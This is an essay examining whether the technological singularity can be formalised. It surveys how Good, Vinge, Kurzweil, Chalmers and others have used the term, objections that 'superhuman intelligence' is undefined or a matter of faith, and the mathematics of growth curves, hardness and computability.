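# Can the technological singularity be formalised?

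## What "singularity" has been used to mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised break in human history that machine intelligence would cause. Beyond that, writers disagree about what the term means. Some use it for an event and others for a period of decades. Some expect machines to surpass people, while others expect people to merge with machines. Only a few use the term to mean that something becomes infinite.

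Critics conclude from this that the word is too vaguely defined to analyse. Other researchers have tried to replace it with equations and theorems. Both positions are easier to judge in light of how authors have used the word since 1958.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gives no date for this singularity and does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite, but nothing in Ulam's text shows that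 either man meant the term technically.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

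The word "all" in Good's definition guarantees that the machine would be better than people at designing machines, but this isn't enough to guarantee an explosion. If the first machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before (5%, then 2.5%), every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but it doesn't establish how large the gains would be or how fast they would come.

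Good thought that someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Later authors often omit this condition when they quote him. He also doubted that anyone could foresee what ultraintelligent designers would do, writing of the later machines, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

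Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that doubt central to the idea. He had used the word "singularity" in a magazine article in 1983, and ten years later he made the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers alone, from large networks that "wake up", from people made superhuman by very close links with computers, or from biologists improving the brain. Vinge argued that progress would speed up once such minds drove it, and would include making still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale.

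Vinge calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thinks science-fiction writers met this difficulty early because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Later in the paper he discusses how superhuman minds might treat people and communicate with each other, so he does not hold to the strongest reading of his claim, which would rule out any statement about the world after the singularity. He also distinguishes "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which differs in more than speed. He suggests that a dog's mind run at high speed might never produce any human insight. He concedes that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expects the best guesses about the future to come from thinking about it.

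The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its widest audience. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their technology as a result. Growth rates would remain finite, although the change would look like a rupture to unenhanced humans. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept to his date of about 2045 and called the word a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend the change. Unlike Vinge, he expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

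### Sorting the senses

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sorted this usage into three senses. In the loose sense, faster and faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, intelligent machines create more intelligent machines, which is Good's mechanism. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses the core sense in his premise-by-premise argument and leaves open whether the process also speeds up or goes to infinity.

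If AI systems did all AI research from 2030, and each generation took exactly one year to build a successor twice as capable, the systems of 2050 would be about a million times as capable as those at the start. This would be a singularity in the core sense, because Good's mechanism would be at work, but not in the strict sense, because capability would be finite at every date. If human scientists instead developed cheap molecular manufacturing without superhuman help, and it upended society in ways nobody foresaw, that would be a singularity in the loose sense but not the core one. Vinge would not call it a singularity either, because he considered superhuman intelligence essential and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, listeners had to know which sense he meant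 before they could check whether he was right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had drawn the lines differently. Yudkowsky (2007), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace ahead | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
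| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future very strange | Nobody less intelligent can predict what such minds will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and the ascent quickly reaches superintelligence |

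Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of computer progress to 2099 is making a forecast that is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. The forecast also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after smarter-than-human minds take it over, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Evidence for "the singularity" in one school's sense can therefore be evidence against it in another's.

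Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, proposed in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Separating these components helps show which one a critic rejects. In Eden's example, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale. But the components are loosely defined. Authors apply "acceleration" to intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and energy flows. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point beyond which people cannot see, like a black hole's event horizon, rather than a gap in a curve. Kurzweil fits the formula only on that reading, because he explicitly denies that there is a mathematical discontinuity. Eden also warns that "singularity"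 covers two very different scenarios, one in which artificial minds become superintelligent and one in which enhanced humans do.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for a hypothesised end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads to it, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism, a feedback loop in which AI systems help to improve AI systems. Chalmers had used "singularity" for the explosion itself.

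### What a mathematical singularity is

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving well. An example is the curve 1/(t* − t), where t is the time in years and t* is a fixed future date. If t* is ten years away, the curve starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 after nine years, 10 with a tenth of a year left, and 100 with less than four days left. It has a finite-time singularity at t*, because it passes every finite level before that date and the formula divides by zero at t* itself. An exponential growth curve has no such singularity, because it doubles at regular intervals and has a finite value at every date.

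The strict sense of the word comes from an argument with the same structure, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. He traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes Yudkowsky's short version from 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years. If speed starts at 1, it reaches 2 at year two, 4 at year three and 8 at year three and a half, and these points lie on the curve 4/(4 − t).

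Chalmers adds that each generation might also be 10% more intelligent than the last. Speed and intelligence would then both pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A thousandfold gain in intelligence would take 73 generations, and the 73rd would have to take about a hundred-trillionth of a second, during which light travels a few thousandths of a millimetre. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process well short of infinity, but argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could still go far beyond the human level before it stopped.

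Shrinking intervals do not guarantee a singularity. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of 2000, would take fourteen years and the next twenty years' worth only seven. That halving does not continue under his rule that the rate of progress doubles each decade. The next two intervals are about four and a half years and three and a half years. Later intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit.

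Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at any date. The function 2 raised to the power 2^t passes four billion at t = 5 and has more than 300 digits at t = 10, but it is finite at every t. Mathematicians call such growth super-exponential. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that discussions of AI have neglected this class of growth, which lies between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity. He shows that a feedback loop cannot produce a finite-time singularity unless its generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle, rapidly approaches zero.

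### Algorithms and scales

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, and a program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can run. A superhuman algorithm is a program that outperforms every human, but this definition is incomplete unless it specifies the task. A chess program is superhuman at chess if it beats every human player, which can be tested by playing matches. "Superhuman in general" is harder to define, because it requires some way to combine performance at chess, proof, persuasion and everything else into one comparison.

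Any such comparison uses a scale, and the two kinds that matter here are ordinal and cardinal. An ordinal scale only ranks things. The finishing order of a race, for instance, shows who came second but not how far behind. A cardinal scale also measures the gaps between things. For example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30.

Good's definition requires only a ranking of intelligence, except for the phrase "far surpass", which depends on the size of the difference. Chalmers's term "superintelligence" also requires comparing the sizes of differences, since it means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Claims about acceleration require this too. If a test only ranks four successive AI systems, we can label them 1, 2, 3, 4, which shows steady progress, or 1, 2, 4, 8, which shows exponential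 growth. Chalmers assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and he calls this assumption a simplification.

### What it takes to formalise a claim

To formalise a claim is to define its terms exactly, derive consequences from the definitions, and say what measurement would bear on the result. Von Neumann's early work gives an example of the first two steps. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had left his idea of ordinal numbers (which extend counting past the finite) somewhat vague. Von Neumann, as Ulam recounts, defined each ordinal number as the set of all smaller ones. Zero is then the empty set, one is the set containing zero, two is the set containing zero and one, and a rigorous theory follows. Pure mathematics needs only these two steps, but a claim about the future of technology also has to match something that people can observe.

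An exact definition achieves little on its own. Yudkowsky mentions an old proposal to define the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. This is clear, but he objects that nothing follows from it, and that a thesis needs an internal structure of argument. Chalmers values such structure because, once the premises and conclusion are set out, opponents can see exactly what they must deny.

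In his strong claim about the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers k more on average, one initial improvement leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and the total is 1 + k + k² + … When k is below 1, the total is finite and equals 1/(1 − k), which gives 10 improvements for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

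The derivation also shows that the claim is incomplete, because k does not specify the timing of the rounds. If k is 2 and every round takes a year, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If every round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Anyone who predicts a sudden ascent must therefore state how long the rounds take as well as a value for k.

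The remaining step is measurement, which requires counting improvements, timing the rounds, and deciding which improvements are "of similar size". Judging size takes a cardinal scale. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, calls for studying the gains from one generation to the next, along with the time and resources each generation takes and how far the gains carry over to other fields. It cautions that gains over a limited number of generations do not establish sustained acceleration. In terms of the chain reaction, k could be above 1 in the first few rounds and below 1 later.

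## The argument that a superhuman algorithm has no definition

Computer scientists can prove exact statements about algorithms because they first specify the problem and a measure of success. Suppose the problem is to sort five items by comparing two at a time, and success means using as few comparisons as possible. Five items have 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. Every such program therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. Some critics of the singularity object that nobody could begin such a proof about an algorithm described only as "more intelligent than humans".

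### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as possible, the argument is this:

1. To prove anything about how well an algorithm performs, one must specify a problem and a measure of success.
2. The phrase "more intelligent than humans" specifies neither.
3. Therefore nobody can prove anything about an algorithm known only by that description.
4. People who argue about such an algorithm anyway must fill the gap with their own notions of the problem and of success, usually without stating them.
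5. These notions differ from person to person, so the debaters are not discussing the same thing.

This section reconstructs the argument from two published ones. In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) hold that the question of whether machines can match or exceed human abilities in general is not well-defined. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, writes in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, compute its limits or test for its presence. He thinks that abbreviations such as AGI and ASI (artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence) sound technical but rest on intuitions about what "smart" means.

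Adams expects attempts at a definition to fail, because people stop calling a mental process "intelligence" once they understand it. For example, compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, once counted as AI. He does not discuss Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which is an exact definition, so his objection is strongest against people who use the word "intelligence" without adopting a definition. He demands that anyone who wants governments to halt AI research first offer a formal theory at least as strict as the one computer scientists have for hard problems.

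Critics often make this argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes superintelligences as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many domains, and the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) points out that Bostrom himself concedes this is vague. Reviewers have complained that, because the book lacks a definition, it draws on different facets of intelligence at different points.

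Such mixing can make an argument invalid. If "intelligence" means the full range of human mental abilities, Good can validly infer that a machine that surpasses people in intelligence is also better at designing machines. But the claim that intelligence will grow in proportion to its current level requires "intelligence" to be a single quantity. An argument that switches from the first meaning to the second does not establish its conclusion, even if each premise is true under the meaning it uses. The remedy is to choose one meaning and check every premise against it.

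### Many dimensions and human yardsticks

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He compares the usual ranking of animals, people and machines on one ladder of intelligence to the mistaken view that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, as calculators already do in arithmetic, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better, because every design involves trade-offs.

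Comparison is still possible when ability has many dimensions. Suppose there are only two abilities and the best human scores 10 on each. A machine that scores 12 and 11 beats the human however the abilities are weighted. A machine that scores 1,000 and 9 is neither better nor worse overall. This is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine works this way, since it requires the machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities.

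Kelly relies on the same meaning when he predicts that no machine will do everything better than people. If that meaning were incoherent, his prediction would be meaningless too, so his disagreement with Good is about what engineers can build. Trade-offs are a weak reason for his prediction because they apply when resources are fixed, and a machine with much more hardware than a brain could run a separate specialist program for each ability. It would only have to do each activity better than people do, not better than every specialised machine does.

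Kelly's argument does expose a weakness in Good's definition. Under it, the machine that scores 1,000 and 9 is not ultraintelligent, even though it might change the world far more than the one that scores 12 and 11. Someone who cares about consequences needs either a different definition or a claim about particular abilities.

According to Chalmers's reply to critics, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objects in *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

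This answers the objection that the conclusion would be trivial, but it doesn't show that a human-centred measure would track the ability that drives the intelligence explosion. A machine could outscore everyone on a test of human reasoning and still be poor at designing its successor, if the test left out skills that good design requires.

### Deleting the word "intelligence"

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, Alexander Kruel, a blogger who posted as XiXiDu, proposed a test of whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a claim. A claim such as "the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world" seems to contain as much information when "use its superhuman intelligence to" is deleted. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" also makes no difference to what anyone should expect to observe. Kruel accepts explanations that name a specific procedure,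 such as the sorting method that put a list in order, but objects when people offer "intelligence" as an explanation in its own right.

One commenter on the post replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". If someone says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we learn that it didn't win through a head start or because its rivals weren't trying. Similarly, "the general won because he was intelligent" excludes luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Both explanations are informative even though they don't describe the underlying mechanism.

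Another commenter asked how an observer could distinguish an intelligent general from a lucky one. In evenly matched battles, one average general in sixteen will win four in a row by chance. Suppose a skilled general always wins. An observer who starts by thinking skill and luck equally likely should put the probability of skill at 16/17, or about 94%, after four wins. If only one general in a hundred has that much skill, the probability is about 14%. More battles would settle the matter, so the claim that a general is skilled can be tested. But the battles test tactics, and this commenter doubted that success in one field is much evidence of success in another.

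Chalmers had already shown how to make the argument without the word "intelligence", which he replaces with two capacities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about and that increases when G increases enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

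Suppose people can build a system with 10% more G than they have, that system can build one with at least 10% more again, and so on. After 49 generations, G has grown more than a hundredfold, unless something like a war or a decision to stop interrupts the process. H rises too. The derivation does not use the word "intelligence", but it does not show that its premises are true, and "10% more" presupposes a scale for G. Chalmers also grants that abilities which go together in humans may not go together in machines.

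A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so any difference in plausibility must come from facts about teaching and machine design. Kruel is right that a forecaster has to supply such facts and cannot rely on the word "intelligence" instead.

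### What hardness results can and cannot rule out

Adams wants the debate to focus on hardness instead of intelligence. Hardness is a concept from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The best-known hard problems are the NP-complete ones. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the answer. One example is choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold without exceeding a weight limit. Almost all experts believe that no efficient general method exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no machine has such a method, however intelligent it is. Adams concludes that hard problems limit machines as well as people.

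These results require a correction to the argument's third step. A theorem about every algorithm also applies to superhuman ones. For example, even a superhuman algorithm needs seven comparisons to sort five items in the worst case. The corrected step is that nobody can prove anything about a superhuman algorithm, described this way, that isn't also true of every other algorithm.

Other critics draw a stronger conclusion from complexity, namely that machines can never get far ahead of people in practice. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern lays out this reasoning in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to reject it. In condensed form, it has five premises:

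1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are hard in the technical sense.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

It would follow that superhuman machines would change little. The arithmetic behind the third premise is sound. If each additional item doubles the work, a machine that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

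But most hardness results concern methods that must give exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. A standard hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Gwern notes that programs have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, the best known tour of 1,904,711 cities was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Go is also hard in its general form, yet programs far surpass human players.

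A small advantage in each round of a long contest can also make the overall result almost certain. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while the highest rating the champion Magnus Carlsen had reached was about 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game between them. Leaving draws aside, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, explains that complexity theory cannot settle the comparison between brains and computers, because a proof that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution would restrict both. Chalmers answered a related objection by noting that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same computational class. The range of ability within that class is what matters for the singularity. Gwern and Adams agree that hardness results rule out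 a machine that can solve every problem quickly.

### Undefined, ambiguous or vague

Adams compares much of the worry about AI to a spreadsheet in which one division by zero causes an error in every cell that depends on the result. Other critics likewise hold that asking when "human-level AI" will arrive is like asking for the value of an undefined expression.

In arithmetic, 1/0 is undefined because no number multiplied by zero gives 1, and being more specific can't change that. The expression 0/0 is undefined because every number multiplied by zero gives 0, so there is no single answer. "Human-level AI" is more like 0/0. Many tests would fit the phrase, and a speaker can make it definite by naming one.

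To show that the phrase "human-level intelligence" is beyond repair, a critic would have to derive a contradiction from it, and nobody has. Set theory has such a contradiction in the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it did not. Human abilities may form an open-ended list, since people can reflect on their own thinking and learn new skills, but that is not a contradiction. Set theorists avoided the paradox by selecting members only from sets they had already defined. Forecasters can likewise choose from a defined list of tasks, such as those in a software engineer's job.

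A term can also be vague and still have clear cases. No exact height makes a person tall, but someone who is 2.1 metres is tall by any reasonable standard. In the discussion of Kruel's post, a commenter observed that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and chef, and that training would not help. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the point with a parable in which two worms, each with 302 neurons, debate whether any creature could greatly exceed them. They ask whether species can be ranked, since each has its own abilities, and a week later builders flatten their compost heap.

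Clear cases give a claim content, and we can reason from them when the conclusion holds wherever we draw the line. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on the exact boundary. If no sharp line separates greater-than-human systems from the rest, he starts the sequence with any clear case that is more intelligent than its creator. But some conclusions depend on the line, such as the year AI will become superhuman. And the gap between dogs and people doesn't show that a similar gap is possible above people, which needs separate evidence.

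### Superhuman at a stated task

The definitional problem disappears once someone names a task, a measure of success and the humans with whom to compare the machine. Maguire and colleagues accept this themselves. They use "emulate" for matching or exceeding human capacity and "simulate" for imitating it with limited success, and they argue that only questions about simulation have useful answers. Their examples show where they draw the line:

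| Question | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Do chess programs play better chess than any human? | Yes |
| Are machines now as good as humans at chess? | Not well-defined |
| Can machines translate better than the average bilingual person? | A question we can ask |
| Can machines translate better than humans? | Not well-defined |

Mathematics allows a stricter check than a chess rating. Suppose a program uses Lean to write a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

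The task is to prove one precise statement in Lean, which either accepts the proof or rejects it. If Lean accepts the proof, the program has outperformed every human up to that date at this task, because everyone who tried before had failed. This test does not require a definition of intelligence. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended conjecture, but they can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, without judging the machine that produced the proof.

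Maguire and colleagues offer a proof that testing can never establish what a hidden program will do. Suppose an examiner asks a program 1,000 questions, gets 1,000 correct answers and concludes that it always answers correctly. A different program could give the same 1,000 answers and be wrong on a question that the examiner never asked. For any finite number of questions, some faulty program would answer them all correctly.

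The proof is valid, but it applies equally to every exam a human doctor or pilot takes. As Maguire and colleagues acknowledge, a good test can still justify high confidence. The Lean example also avoids the difficulty, because the correctness of a finished proof doesn't depend on what its author does next.

Maguire and colleagues also object that a program may beat every individual and still not beat humanity as a whole, because people keep building stronger programs. AlphaGo Zero, for example, beat its predecessor AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. They infer that humanity must know something about Go that the defeated program does not. This is doubtful, because AlphaGo Zero's makers knew how to build a program that learns Go, which is different from knowing how to play at that level. The inference also assumes that people make the improvements. In an intelligence explosion, machines would design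 their own successors, and humanity could no longer take credit for each improvement. Whether that will happen is a factual question, which defining "humanity as a whole" cannot settle.

### What the critic can still say about general ability

A critic can accept that "superhuman" has a settled meaning for chess and proofs but deny that "superhuman in general" has one. Someone has to choose which tasks count towards the general verdict. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but nobody has a complete list of them, and a machine that failed at a single obscure one would not qualify.

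Averaging the scores avoids that problem but requires weights. Suppose people score 50 on each of two tasks and a machine scores 90 and 30. With equal weights, the machine leads 60 to 50. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, the machine trails 50 to 45, even though its scores on the tasks are the same. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure fixes the weights by a mathematical rule, but a critic can question the choice of rule.

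Some activities also lack a standard that is independent of people. Lean can reject a proof that every mathematician believes, but no comparable check exists for a translation, because the speakers of a language determine what counts as correct. A panel can judge that a machine translates better than any individual translator, but it is hard to say what translating better than all speakers together would mean. Success at tasks with exact checks is therefore limited evidence about tasks that depend on judgement.

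The critic can fairly conclude that a forecast of "superhuman AI by 2030" is incomplete until the forecaster supplies the tasks, the measures and a way to combine them. But a forecast of an intelligence explosion does not necessarily need a definition of general ability. A forecaster could predict only that machines will surpass every human on a stated set of AI research tasks, and that each generation will use this ability to build a better one. The dispute would then be about whether ability at AI research is self-amplifying in the way Chalmers requires of G, and which other abilities would rise with it. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

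## The argument that belief in a singularity is faith

Someone who accepts that the word "singularity" means something can still question people's reasons for believing that a singularity will happen. Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician, does so with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012). Fideism is the view that one ought to believe certain things despite having little or no evidence for them. Some religious thinkers, such as Søren Kierkegaard, have defended it, but the three authors doubt that it has any place in science and engineering.

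They use "singularity" to mean the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They argue only that those who believe in it are fideists, not that it won't happen.

### Proof, perception or neither

Bringsjord and colleagues compare the singularity with Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. Both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. In their view, belief in such an event can rest on one of three grounds:

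| Ground | What the believer has |
|---|---|
| Rationalism | A logically valid argument in which every premise is at least probable |
| Empiricism | Direct perception of the event or the beings involved, perhaps extended by valid reasoning |
| Fideism | Neither: every argument for the belief has a premise that is no better than a coin toss |

They grade premises on a scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The levels above evenly balanced are, in ascending order, probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident (for example, that there is a cup in front of you) and certain.

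They then examine Chalmers's version of Good's argument. There will be human-level AI; if so, there will be AI above the human level; and if so, there will be superintelligence. The argument is valid, so whether its conclusion is established depends on the premises. They say the first premise is not certain, because we can suppose without contradiction that human minds do something no ordinary computer can. They consider this possibility serious enough to leave reasonable doubt about the premise. They say the premise is not evident either, because nothing we perceive supports it. In 2012, for example, a sharp toddler could still use language far better than any machine.

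They also deny that the premise is probable. They argue that AI began with Aristotle's logic over two thousand years ago, yet computers still could not solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument". To strengthen it, they add that nobody has explained how a machine above the human level would differ from a person.

Under the framework, no forecast can rest on perception. Nobody has seen the solar eclipse of August 2027, but astronomers predict it by reasoning from past observations. The question is therefore whether the premises about AI are probable.

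Grading premises one at a time also gives odd results. Suppose one forecaster gives each premise a 60% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. He considers every premise probable, but the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Another forecaster gives the first premise 45% and the other two 95% each, for a combined chance of about 41%. If both came to believe the conclusion, only the second would be a fideist under this framework, although he has better grounds for believing it.

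Neither forecaster should believe outright that a singularity is coming, but both have reason to study the possibility. Chalmers suggests that even a 1% chance within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. His claim is also weaker than the one Bringsjord and colleagues attack, since he allows that a singularity may take centuries and that a catastrophe or a decision to stop could prevent it. The charge of faith does not apply to someone who can defend the probability they give.

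### No proof, no evidence, no clear content

People who call a belief "faith" may mean that nobody has proved it, that there is no evidence for it, or that it has no clear content. Critics often fail to separate these charges. For example, Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) has a passage headed "The problem of proof" that complains of a lack of evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad makes only the charge about evidence, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the hypothesis have given too little support for their assumptions about growth.

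The lack of proof matters little, because nobody can prove a forecast about technology. Vinge made this point in a reply published with the chapter, where he wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with observations and experiments meant to disprove as much as possible, as quickly as possible. He conceded that even this is rarely achievable for future technology, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

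Vinge was also content for some people to be fideists, because he thought entrepreneurs without some faith would produce fewer innovations. That may justify tolerating faith in people who build things, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to think their forecasts are true.

It is hard to argue both that there is no evidence for the singularity and that the claim has no content. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2011 abstract of the same argument by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, says that the comparison with a toddler counts against the singularity. An observation can count against a claim only if the claim affects what we should expect to observe. Anyone who uses the toddler as evidence therefore accepts that the claim has some content.

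### Evidence that has been overtaken

The comparison with a toddler no longer holds. Language models now converse at length on almost any subject, which no toddler can do.

Bringsjord and colleagues' second example was that no machine could take the mathematical description of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers and write a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in beginners' programming exercises. Vinge replied in the same volume that the task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. Language models now write programs far harder than beginners' exercises.

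Taken literally, the programming test is too hard for anyone, because it covers every function. For example, one function gives 1 for every input if NP-complete problems have an efficient solution, and 0 for every input if they don't. A one-line program computes it either way, but nobody knows which program is correct.

These changes remove the main observations behind the authors' doubts about human-level AI, so by their own standards they should now consider the first premise more probable. But a machine that converses well might still be unable to design a better machine, or might design one that is only slightly better, so the second and third premises need separate evidence.

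Bringsjord still had doubts in December 2022. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he contrasts chess, which has a fixed algorithm, with creative work, for which nobody knows a fully effective one. But programmers do not need to know such an algorithm in advance. AlphaGo Zero's makers did not need to know how to play Go at its level.

### What a faster mind would add

Bringsjord and colleagues object that believers in a singularity cannot say what a machine above the human level would do differently. They want an answer in terms of which functions people and machines can compute, and they reject speed as an answer. They argue that we already know an algorithm for perfect chess, which is to search every line of play. If aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to run it, they say, we "really wouldn't be that impressed".

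Speed matters more than this suggests. Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need over a hundred million times the age of the universe to finish. We know the algorithm but cannot use it, so beings who could use it would have an ability that we lack.

Vinge's reply gives the claim definite content. In Turing's test, a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell them apart. A machine that passes this test and is then run much faster would be weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, and he argues that building one is as specific a goal as passing the test itself. His reply answers the charge of faith for weak superhumanity but not for strong superhumanity.

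The critics come close to agreeing in a footnote, where they imagine machines that gain access to all the world's digital information and use it to prevent crimes. They call this idea coherent and possibly even likely, but deny that it involves any fundamentally new function. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call such machines superintelligent.

### The argument from computability

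Bringsjord has also argued, separately from the argument about faith, that machines can never surpass people. If he is right, it doesn't matter how good the evidence for a singularity is. His argument uses the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of instructions and has unlimited memory. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and nothing more.

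There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could solve it. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if that program stops, and stops otherwise. If we give D its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

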